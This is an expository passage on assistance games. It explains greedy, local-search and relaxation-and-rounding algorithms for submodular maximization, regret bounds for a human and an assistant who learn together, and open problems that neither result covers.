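A greedy planner first assigns tea to the hall. Assigning tea to the study was worth 0.495 alone but now adds nothing, because anyone who wants tea can ring from the hall. The planner finishes with a value of 0.55. The best table assigns an umbrella to the hall and tea to the study, for a value of $0.495 + 0.45 = 0.945$, so the greedy result is 58% of the best value.

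The greedy method guarantees only half of the best value under a matroid constraint. In *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, Filmus and Ward (2012) raise the guarantee to 63% by following the greedy method with a series of swaps. Both stages use a modified score that favors sets that would stay good after losing some of their items. In the example, swapping tea in the hall for the umbrella is enough to reach the best table.

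The greedy method does better when the human's actions are pure signals, as in the earlier example of the bell and the boxes of books, because the only limit is then on the number of different replies. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that the greedy method guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best value under such a limit, as *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026) recounts. In the books example, it picks box C and then A or B, which achieves 5/6 of the best value.

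### The approximation algorithm

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a different method, from Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization*. It lets the planner include a fraction of each pair, provided that the fractions for each human action add up to at most 1. Let $y_1$ be the fraction for tea in the hall, $y_2$ for tea in the study and $y_3$ for the umbrella in the hall. The relaxed value is

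$$0.55\,\big[0.1\, y_1 + 0.9 \min(1,\, y_1 + y_2)\big] + 0.45\, y_3, \qquad y_1 + y_3 \le 1.$$

The 0.1 is the extra value of tea in the hall over tea in the study. For whole choices, the formula gives the same values as before. It is also concave, so a planner that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck at an inferior solution. Starting from tea in both rooms, the planner can move a fraction of 0.1 from tea in the hall to the umbrella, which loses 0.0055 and gains 0.045. By continuing in this way, it reaches the best table.

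The best fractions are generally not whole numbers, so the algorithm must round them. It picks one reply for each human action at random, using the fractions as probabilities. This rounding lowers the guarantee to 63%. Suppose $n$ pairs for different human actions would each satisfy a goal, and each has a fraction of $1/n$. The goal counts as fully satisfied in the relaxed value, but independent rounding leaves out all the pairs with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$. This is 0.25 for two pairs and approaches $1/e$, or about 0.37, as $n$ grows. On average, rounding always preserves at least $1 - 1/e$ of the relaxed value.

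The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its guarantee matches the hardness limit described earlier. The guarantee is still weak for some easy games. In the soup-or-sandwich game, it promises 63% of the best possible score of 4.7, or 2.97, which is less than the 3.4 the pair gets if the robot always cooks soup. But in tests by Si Salem and colleagues on five problems, such as choosing locations for facilities, the method always beat 63%.

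### Learning without a common planner

In the repeated game, the goal can change from round to round, and neither player knows in advance how often each goal will occur. Unlike the robot in a standard assistance game, the assistant sees the reward after each round. It still doesn't see the goal, so it can't calculate what another reply would have earned.

The human runs the approximation algorithm privately, updates it with each goal, and plays the human's half of the resulting policy pair. The assistant learns its own half by trial and error, with a separate learning program for each human action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total regret whose two main terms are the regret of the human's algorithm and the assistant's loss while it catches up with changes in the human's policy.

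This second part is small only if the human rarely changes policy. The algorithm therefore uses an optimizer that usually keeps its previous choice, and it reuses the same random numbers for rounding, so the table changes only when the fractions do. If we ignore logarithms and the numbers of actions, the human changes policy about $\sqrt{T}$ times in $T$ rounds. When an assistant has to follow $p$ changes, it loses about $\sqrt{Tp}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ for $p = \sqrt{T}$.

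The shared code removes most of this loss. Before play, the human and the assistant agree on a random sequence of human actions that announces a change, and on a code for the assistant's possible reply tables. With ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, the announcement takes eight rounds and sending the new table takes ten. The chance that the human produces the announcement by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. The players lose at most 18 rounds of reward per change, so the total regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate. Halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds with the code and 16 times as many without it.

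The bounds also grow with the number of actions. Without the code, the main term is

$$|A^H|^{5/4}\, |A^R|^{3/4}\, T^{3/4},$$

times a logarithm. With ten actions each, the first two factors multiply to 100. Even without the logarithm and constants, this exceeds $T$, the largest possible regret, until the players reach $10^8$ rounds. With the code, the corresponding figure is about 40,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose. The scheme suits two programs better than a person and an assistant, since a person would have to run the optimizer and spend 18 rounds transmitting a code.

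The guarantees also require the sequence of goals to be fixed in advance. With three goals and two signals, an adversary who chooses each goal in response to earlier play can force an expected regret of at least $T/6$ against the best fixed pair. That pair can succeed in at least 2/3 of the rounds by serving the two most common goals. The learners choose their policies independently given the history, so the adversary can always find a goal on which they succeed at most half the time. If regret is measured against 63% of the best value, the same argument gives regret proportional to $T$ only if there are at least five goals and four signals.

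### Games outside both results

In many assistance games, the human has one goal throughout a long task and reveals it gradually. For someone cooking one of ten recipes, the first ingredient might rule out half of them, and the next two might rule out all but one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's theorem covers long tasks, but it requires the first ingredient to identify the recipe. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow an ingredient to stand for several recipes, but in their game the robot responds only once before the next round, when the goal may change. They leave longer interactions with a fixed goal as an open problem.

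Neither result covers a robot with private observations, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list as an open case too.
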